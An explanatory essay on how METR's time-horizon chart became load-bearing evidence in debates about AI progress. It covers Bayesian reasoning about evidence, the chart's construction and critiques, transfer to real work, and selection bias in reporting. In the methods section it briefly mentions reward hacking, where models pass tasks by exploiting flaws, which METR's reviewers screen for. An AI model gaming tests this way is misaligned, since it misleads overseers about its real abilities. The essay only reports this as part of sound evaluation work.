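# How Single Charts Become Load-Bearing Evidence in Public Debates about AI Capability

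## What load-bearing evidence is

Load-bearing evidence is a finding whose removal would substantially change a conclusion. Public debates about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) is, and how fast it is improving, often rest on a single chart or percentage. The best-known example is the time-horizon chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's release date against the length of the software tasks it can complete about half the time, and shows that length rising steeply. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs.

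People draw opposite conclusions from the METR chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes techno-optimists who take it as a sign that machines will soon be able to do most of what a skilled person can do, and people worried about AI safety who take it as a sign of approaching catastrophe. Both groups think progress is fast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was less impressed by the same data. Task length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, but Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a much faster pace and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* presents a similar change of pace as evidence of acceleration.

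In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the chart and the forecasts built on it badly mislead, because OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work show AI managing far shorter tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam's extrapolations of the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had released an update the day before Naam's article. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

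Sceptics also rely on single numbers, such as the claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail. Another comes from METR itself, whose 2025 randomised trial found that software developers worked 19% slower with AI tools. According to The Star, sceptics treated that result as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype. In early 2026, METR estimated in a follow-up that the tools now probably sped developers up by about 20%, so anyone who had relied only on the earlier result had to reconsider their view of AI coding.

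### The removal test

Similar ideas appeared earlier in planning and intelligence analysis. In Assumption-Based Planning, a method developed by the American research organisation RAND, an assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing". Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book for CIA analysts, includes a similar step in a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst identifies the few items of evidence that drive a conclusion and considers what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading. Analysts who do this often find that a handful of items support their judgment, and that most of the material they had gathered made little difference to it.

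For a finding, the test runs as follows: delete it, keep everything else, and see how far the conclusion moves. Probability theory puts numbers on this. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will do most of the work of software engineers within three years. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, here 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The reader then sees a chart. Its likelihood ratio is how much more probable the chart would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If such a chart had a 60% chance of appearing in a world where the claim is true and a 20% chance in a world where it is false, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

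odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. Without the chart, the probability is 20%, so the chart accounts for 23 percentage points. A company that would reorganise its staff at any probability above 40% would do so with the chart but not without it.

Removing a finding is different from learning its opposite. If the same study had come out the other way, the ratio would have been 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5, and belief would have fallen to 11%. RAND's test negates the assumption, so it is harsher than the removal test, which only returns readers to the belief they would hold without the finding.

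The result also depends on where the reader started. Someone who began at 50% would rise to 75% on seeing the chart, while someone who began at 90% would rise only to 96%, and would change their mind little if the chart were withdrawn. It depends on the reader's other evidence too. If the first reader, who began at 20%, had five independent findings, each with a ratio of 3, their belief would reach 98%, and removing one finding would lower it only to 95%. When several independent findings support a conclusion in this way, no single one is load-bearing. However, removing the chart also means removing any evidence that depends on it, so if the other four "findings" are newspaper articles about the chart, they have to be removed as well.

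### Reading a chart

Readers need to know how a chart came about to judge how large a likelihood ratio it deserves.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. METR's chart is based on over a hundred software tasks, most of which human experts also completed while being timed. A *trend line* summarises the direction of a set of points. METR's original line, through models released from 2019 to early 2025, showed task length doubling about every seven months. Such charts often use a *log scale*, an axis on which equal distances mean equal multiples. Going from one hour to two takes up as much height as going from eight to sixteen, so steady doubling looks like a straight line.

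A *confidence interval* is a range that shows the statistical uncertainty in an estimate, given the method's assumptions. In a January 2026 note on the chart's limitations, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The assumptions matter because, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, METR's intervals reflect the choice of tasks but leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.

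*External validity* is how far a result holds outside the conditions in which researchers measured it. METR reports on the chart's own page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it against fixed criteria. An *intermediary* is anyone or anything that relays a finding, such as a press office, a journalist or an AI summariser. The Newsroom America article summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, so its readers received METR's finding through two intermediaries.

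### Strength, reliance and deserved weight

Arguments about famous charts tend to conflate how strong the finding is, how much weight people put on it, and how much weight it deserves, though these can differ.

The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which can't be calculated until someone states the claim. In Heuer's example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data behind METR's chart to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore much stronger evidence about the pace of improvement on METR's tasks than about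 the exact hours any one model can manage. It is weaker still as evidence about employment, and METR states that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

People tend to give weak evidence too much weight and strong evidence too little. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a claim with even odds of being true and then a single clue, whose reliability they varied over 16 levels. When the clue was right less than 60% of the time, people moved their beliefs too far, and they treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. When it was right two-thirds of the time or more, they moved too little. The crossover came at 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The fitted curve implies that people would treat a finding with a ratio of 20 as if the ratio were between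 7 and 8. Participants also paid for too many weak clues and too few strong ones, and they gave too little weight to the number of clues. The same pattern appeared in sports betting and in options on the American stock market.

This suggests that a lone weak chart will tend to get more credit than it should and a body of good studies less. But people in the experiment faced an abstract puzzle with stated probabilities, whereas a chart doesn't state how strongly it supports a claim. An older explanation may fit steep curves better. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) cites work by the psychologists Griffin and Tversky, who held that people attend too much to how extreme a piece of information is and too little to how statistically reliable it is. Readers can see at once that a line rises steeply, but to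 judge its reliability they need details such as the number of people who timed each task, which is in an appendix.

The weight a finding deserves depends on its strength and on what else is known. Dewar distinguishes between assumptions that are load-bearing and assumptions that are vulnerable, meaning likely to fail. A spouse's birthday dinner and a first date both depend entirely on the other person being free, but that assumption is much safer for the spouse. A single chart can likewise deserve great weight if the measurement is sound and nothing better exists. Naam concedes this about the forecasters he criticises, who he thinks did their best when nobody had data from real work. If he is right that such data now exist, the chart deserves less weight than it did, even though the chart itself is no worse.

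Witkin is more critical. He argues that METR timed too few people, drew them from its own professional network and paid them by the hour, and that the benchmark therefore provides almost no substantive information about AI's future effects. A reader replied beneath the article that the chart plainly contains some signal, so people should update on it at least somewhat, and that critics would do better to predict exactly where the results will fail to generalise. The reader seems right about how to argue the point. Witkin's complaints seriously weaken claims about hours, but a flawed finding is still informative unless the chart would have looked the same whether or not models were improving. Witkin also argues that the flaws may distort the slope. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it could not test whether stronger engineers had timed the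 harder tasks.

### When a measure becomes a meme

In March 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, described METR's analysis as "load-bearing" for people who predict that AI is about to take off. He argues that a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision", and that people then attach meanings to it that are false, misleading or not what its makers intended. His first example is the belief that METR's chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

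Thompson offers this as an update to Goodhart's law, the maxim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. But the two problems work differently. Goodhart's law concerns people who change what they do to score well when they are measured. *How to game the METR plot* describes how a company could lengthen its model's time horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, because METR had few tasks lasting several hours and many of them came from such contests. The model's score would then rise more than its general ability, and a high score would become weaker evidence of that ability.

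Thompson's problem is that readers replace the claim a chart supports with a broader one. They go from "models are completing longer software tasks" to "AI will soon replace office workers", but keep a level of confidence that only the first claim justified. This can happen even when the measurement is as good as it was and its likelihood ratio for the original claim is unchanged. New test tasks would help against gaming but wouldn't stop this substitution. Both problems can affect the same chart, and The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores.

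In METR's January note, a main contributor to the original paper supported this diagnosis, writing that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. A common mistake is to read the time horizon as the length of time an AI can work on its own. Still, Thompson's maxim generalizes from one prominent case, and a chart can become popular without losing any precision that people were using. A minister who forgets the confidence intervals and remembers only that the time horizon has been doubling every few months still remembers the better-supported part of the chart.

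A chart becomes a meme partway through a longer process. Researchers first make a finding, and editors, commentators and social media users pick it out from many others. Other people retell it, and later writers cite it, often relying on one another instead of the original, until the repetition can look like independent confirmation. Forecasters extend it into the future. By then governments, companies and investors may be acting on it, and the public may hold beliefs that a later correction would have to change.

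## How METR's time-horizon chart is made and what it supports

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time-horizon chart to get around a problem with ordinary benchmarks. Models soon score near the top of any one benchmark, and there is no simple way to compare a 2019 model's score on an easy test with a 2025 model's score on a hard one. The chart puts every model on a single scale of human working time. Each point combines a set of tasks, records of how long people took to do them and which ones the model completed, and a curve that relates the two records.

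### Tasks, people and model runs

The original suite had 170 tasks. HCAST, a varied set of software tasks, supplied 97 that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR added 66 very short tasks, of 1 to 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023. In one three-second task, the model picks the shell script from a list of four file names. In a 56-minute task, it writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. In an eight-hour task, it tries to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt, so each task needs a result that a program can check.

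The human times come from contractors METR calls baseliners, who have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work as quickly as possible. For the 2025 paper they made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times). If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. Failed attempts are excluded, and on HCAST and RE-Bench together only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no baselines.

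The models then try the same tasks. Each model runs in a *scaffold*, a program that lets it run commands and see the results, so that it can work through many steps as an agent. In the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR now launches six runs per task. Every run is scored as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, a run passes if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and they decide the final score of any suspicious run.

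### From runs to a trend

Models fail more often as tasks get longer. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. The horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%, because the exponent is zero when t equals h. METR picks the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Some tasks closely resemble one another, so METR groups tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

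If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, a 240-minute task is two doublings longer than its horizon. The exponent is therefore 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2) = 1 / 4.32, or about 23%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds of success are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

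A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over tasks, and few individual tasks have a success rate near 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is a regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. In the 2025 paper, horizons ran from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in April 2025, a gap of nearly 12 doublings. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. That interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times on random redraws of the task families,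 tasks and runs.

Release dates enter only at this stage. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians from the University of California, Berkeley, stress this point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data. They note that nothing in the horizon calculation forces later models to score higher, so the exponential growth is an empirical result, which they don't dispute.

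### New tasks, a correction and saturation

METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or models could cheat. It also moved the tests from METR's own software to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute, which made little difference to the results.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
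|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR reused the three oldest models' earlier scores instead of retesting them. But on the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made recent progress appear about a quarter faster, even though the models were largely the same and only the test had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

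The larger suite narrowed the intervals. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for its successor, Opus 4.6, which METR tested in February. METR put the horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and now considered that much too conservative. But she didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the benchmark was nearly *saturated*, meaning that the best models could do almost every task in it. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original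 calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less.

Saturation also makes the horizon estimate depend more on the statistical method. On 3 March METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure, an unneeded penalty on steep curves. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. A strong model passes most of the suite, so nearly all the data lie on the high part of its curve. The penalty made the curve flatter, and a flatter curve that still matches those successes crosses the 50% line further to the right, at a longer horizon.

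Barry's March 2026 research note for METR shows that results near the top of the suite can be odd. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When Barry altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

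Since 8 May, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR posted the notice the same day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the last point on that version of the chart.

The next version came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with results from a harder suite. The full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

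Both Faisal and Newsroom America compare this 3.6-month doubling time with a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which makes the pace look almost steady. The original chart's figure in March 2025 was seven months. Four months is closer to the Time Horizon 1.1 result for models since 2023. For models since 2024, that suite gives a doubling time of 89 days, which is faster than 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Because the tasks and periods differ, none of these comparisons can show on its own whether progress has recently sped up or slowed down.

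### How well the chart measures hours

Nathan Witkin's complaints about how METR recruited and paid its baseliners apply most directly to the chart's level, the number of hours METR assigns to a model. Hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry, and if the baseliners worked slowly, tasks look longer than they are and models look more capable. His objection to the published confidence intervals is correct because the bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but treats each task's length as exact.

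The task lengths are noisy. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that it used an expert's estimate instead for 29% of tasks in the current suite. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that 80% of single attempts took between about a third of the true length and three times the true length. For estimated lengths, the range was a quarter to four times. Several researchers have since worked out how much this noise and METR's choices of method matter.

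| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Different draw of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | METR |
| Correction for random error in human times | About 30% lower at the frontier, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | METR |
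| Failed human attempts included | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Systematic error as large as the spread between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

Even random errors in task length cause an upward bias at the top of the suite. Few tasks really take 20 hours, so a task labeled 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter one that somebody timed or guessed badly than a longer one with too low a label. A model that solves it still gets credit for 20 hours. To estimate the size of the bias, Barry added extra noise to the data, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The 30% in the table comes from that extrapolation, which is why its range is so wide.

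Witkin is right that the intervals are too narrow, but leaving out random error in the human times narrows them only slightly. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty, the intervals widened by 14%, because the choice of tasks had already made them wide. A systematic error in the human times is more serious, since more baseliners of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

Slow baseliners could make the measured task lengths too long, but another possible systematic error would make them too short. When someone gives up on a task after six hours, finishing it would probably have taken them longer, but METR discards the attempt and averages only the times of people who finished. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, replied in a January 2026 note for METR that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, though he accepts that counting failures would make the measured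 lengths longer. He also concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, and that different conventions for the human times could change horizons by more than a quarter.

These corrections can't simply be added up, but they show roughly how much the estimate could change. Most of METR's own alternatives would lower the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to between 7 and 11 hours. If ErnestScribbler's percentages for failed attempts apply to that model, including those attempts would raise the estimate from 12 hours to between 15 and 18.

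Witkin's worry about contamination, that models may have seen the test tasks in training, is partly testable because about 15% of the tasks are public. Barry removed them and recalculated. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage came from RE-Bench, where all five tasks in the current suite are public. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model was also strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects the drop shows how far a handful of tasks can move the result. That seems plausible, and it is a reason for caution about the hour estimates. The test also can't detect training on tasks that resemble METR's, which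 could help a model on both public and private tasks.

The biggest uncertainty about the level of the time horizon is whose working time the hours refer to. Kwa and colleagues had people fix real issues in METR's own code, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents did as well as the chart would predict from the contractors' times, but worse than it would predict from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly two hours of work for a capable newcomer, whom METR suggests thinking of as a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project might do the same work in 10 or 20 minutes.

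METR's time-horizon estimates are good enough to distinguish a model that can do five-minute tasks from one that can do five-hour tasks, but too rough to rank two leading models released within a few months of each other. Kwa thinks there is little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and he had "no idea" whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

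### How well the chart measures the pace of progress

Most of these errors matter much less for the slope. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also double, which on a log scale would move all the points up equally and leave the slope unchanged. Errors from the choice of tasks are also largely shared, since a suite with easy tasks raises every model's score. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single point on it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found stable doubling times, as this reasoning would predict.

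An error that grew with task length would be more damaging. Suppose the times were right for the shortest tasks and three times too long for the longest, with the error rising steadily in between. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. The true span would be 11.7 doublings, so a measured doubling time of 207 days should have been about 235. Growth would be noticeably slower but still rapid, and METR defends the long-run trend on these grounds in its January note.

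The defence is weaker for recent years. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 16-hour horizon takes only four doublings. If the tasks with 16-hour labels really take eight hours, the true number of doublings is three, and a doubling time of 90 days becomes 120. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent mistake in estimating how long they take could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of long tasks but did not fix this, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

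The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test also grows with task length, but it may weaken the critics' case. If METR's stronger engineers took the harder tasks, they would have finished them faster than typical baseliners. The long tasks would then look too short relative to the short ones, and the true pace of improvement would be faster than the chart shows.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian examined this assumption by replacing log₂ t in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve whose shape was fitted to the data and was the same for all 26 AI models. They then fitted a fuller version that lets two tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. It uses item-response theory, a set of methods from exam design that jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

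They found that the difficulty of tasks in this suite for AI rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the time they take humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases on the chart. Their estimates also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a baseline did, and METR had itself found that baseline more accurate than its published method.

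The flat stretch affects claims that progress has accelerated. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, near the start of the stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR added in April 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, beyond the end of it. Some of the rapid growth measured from 2023 or 2024 may therefore consist of doublings that were unusually easy to achieve. The flat stretch can't explain later growth, since the leading models were already beyond it, but METR has the fewest reliable human times for those years.

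Defenders of the chart also appeal to other benchmarks. METR applied the same method in several other domains and again found exponential growth, though at different levels. Witkin rejects this argument in a reply at Transformer, a publication about AI. He says many of the other horizons rely on annotators' guesses instead of measured human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies are tuning their models for all of these benchmarks. He argues that the agreement between the benchmarks can't show that METR's trend is robust, because they share so many sources of error.

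He has a good point about independence. For the reasons above, though, guessed times mostly affect the level, and they could create a trend in one domain after another only if the errors followed a particular pattern. His complaint about tuning is more serious because tuning could make every line steeper at once. Even then, the models would really be getting better at the kind of tasks on the benchmark, though they might not be getting better at anything else.

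The transcripts of the runs also suggest that the improvement is real. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by cause. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, and the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed.

There is therefore good evidence of steep exponential growth on software tasks that a program can check. The exact rate is less certain, and whether growth has sped up since 2024 is even less certain. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit the Time Horizon 1.1 results equally well but give very different forecasts.

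### How far the results transfer to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and Witkin considers them unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this complaint. They scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment changed while the model was working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the shorter figure is partly due to how annotators estimated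 the time humans would need.

These checks are limited evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy puzzles, because even the messiest task in the suite had to be one that a program could score. Kwa explains why this is a problem in a note for METR. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed, and any task with an automatic check can be used for this training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would need tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on, which is hard to achieve. There may also be selection bias, since METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage within a year or two.

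Evidence from other measures fits this concern. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. A software engineer draws a similar distinction between month-long projects in a review that shares the title of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The engineer is sure that within five years models will complete half of the projects that come with a reliable test of correctness. But in much real software work, it is unclear what counts as correct, nobody is there to check, and mistakes can have consequences.

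Time horizons can be much shorter outside software. Kwa reports that they are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models perceived images poorly. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within programming, the time a task takes humans sometimes fails to predict how difficult it is for models. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which presumably rises with the time it takes, had no correlation with whether a model could do it, and Kwa doesn't know why.

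A manager can't safely hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that level of reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, which is more than the whole current suite contains, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Longer horizons also don't reduce human work in proportion, because a more capable model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. Projects lasting months usually involve other people, and the suite Kwa was describing had no tasks in which the model works back and forth with a person.

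METR's November 2026 update addressed judgment more directly. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. Another was to grade philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people. Newsroom America's account of the first task seems inconsistent. It reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. On any of these readings, models were still much weaker at this work than at coding. If the comparison with a year earlier is right, they were also improving.

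Two verbal grades are too few to establish a rate of improvement, however, and the company-internal figures that Naam relies on cover a much shorter period than METR's chart. The level on real work is probably well below the level on the chart. It is much less clear whether the slope is also lower, because performance on the messier tasks in METR's suite improved about as fast as on the others, and nobody has a comparable series for work that requires judgment. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

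## Why some results spread and others do not

The public sees only the results that somebody passes on, and these are not a random sample of what researchers produce. An editor who picks ten studies out of a hundred can describe all ten correctly and still mislead readers about the hundred. METR's time-horizon chart, published in March 2025, spread widely enough to reach the public. So did an experiment METR released four months later, which seemed to point the other way.

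### How accurate reports can mislead

*The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) presents a computer model of this kind of selection. Each event has a value, such as the severity of a hurricane season, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Zero is the value society regards as unremarkable, which may differ from the true average. A journalist sees every event and chooses which to report. Readers assume the reports are a fair sample and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each one. In each simulation, a reader receives 1,000 reports.

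When journalists report everything, readers end up with accurate beliefs, so any error in the other simulations comes from the reporting. One practice the researchers studied is *extremity bias*, in which journalists report accurately but cover only events further than a set distance from zero. Suppose the true average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is 1, all values the researchers tried. About 31% of events lie above 1 and about 7% below −1, so journalists report 38% of events. The reported events average 1.09, and readers come to believe that the average is more than twice its true value.

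If the true average were zero, the high and low reports would balance and readers would get the average right, though they would still think events varied more than they do. Readers are misled most when society is wrong about what is normal. Mistaken expectations then determine which events seem extreme enough to report, and those reports lead to further mistakes.

In a second version of the model, readers have confirmation bias, so they are more likely to ignore a report the further it is from what they already believe. Extremity bias then splits the public, because readers who start on different sides of zero have no moderate reports to learn from and drift towards opposite extremes. Even two readers who start with identical beliefs can end up far apart if they see different reports first. The same split can occur when journalists try to be fair by pairing each report with one from the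 other side. Exaggerating the numbers also misleads readers, but it doesn't polarise them in this way.

The readers in the model never suspect that journalists prefer extremes, and they don't become less certain when reports conflict, though real people often do. Society's idea of normal also never changes. Mohseni and colleagues offer their results as hypotheses to test. They assume a preference for extremes, based on accounts of journalists' incentives, and don't measure how strong it is. Unlike the model's events, studies of AI measure different tools and tasks, each with some error. The model shows that true reports can mislead, but not how far they have misled people about AI.

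### The largest of 20 estimates

Errors of measurement make selection worse. Suppose 20 teams independently measure how much time an AI tool saves. The true saving is 10%, and each team's estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If Φ(m) is the chance that one estimate lies less than m standard deviations above the truth, the chance that all 20 do is Φ(m)²⁰. Setting this to one half gives Φ(m) = 0.966 and m = 1.82, so the largest estimate is as likely as not to exceed the truth by more than 1.82 standard deviations. Its average excess is slightly higher:

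expected excess = ∫ x · 20 · φ(x) · Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87

Here φ is the bell curve. The formula weights each value x by the chance that one estimate lands there and the other 19 fall below it.

The largest of the 20 estimates should therefore be a saving of about 28.7%, and by symmetry the smallest should be −8.7%, an apparent slowdown. Readers who saw only these two studies would think researchers disagreed about the tool, even though all 20 teams had done sound work.

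The largest estimate's expected excess over the true value grows slowly with the number of studies, from 1.16 standard deviations for five to 2.51 for a hundred. Small studies have larger standard deviations, so they are more likely to produce the extreme estimates. If another team repeated the study with the largest estimate, the new result would on average be 10%, and readers could mistake the drop for a reversal.

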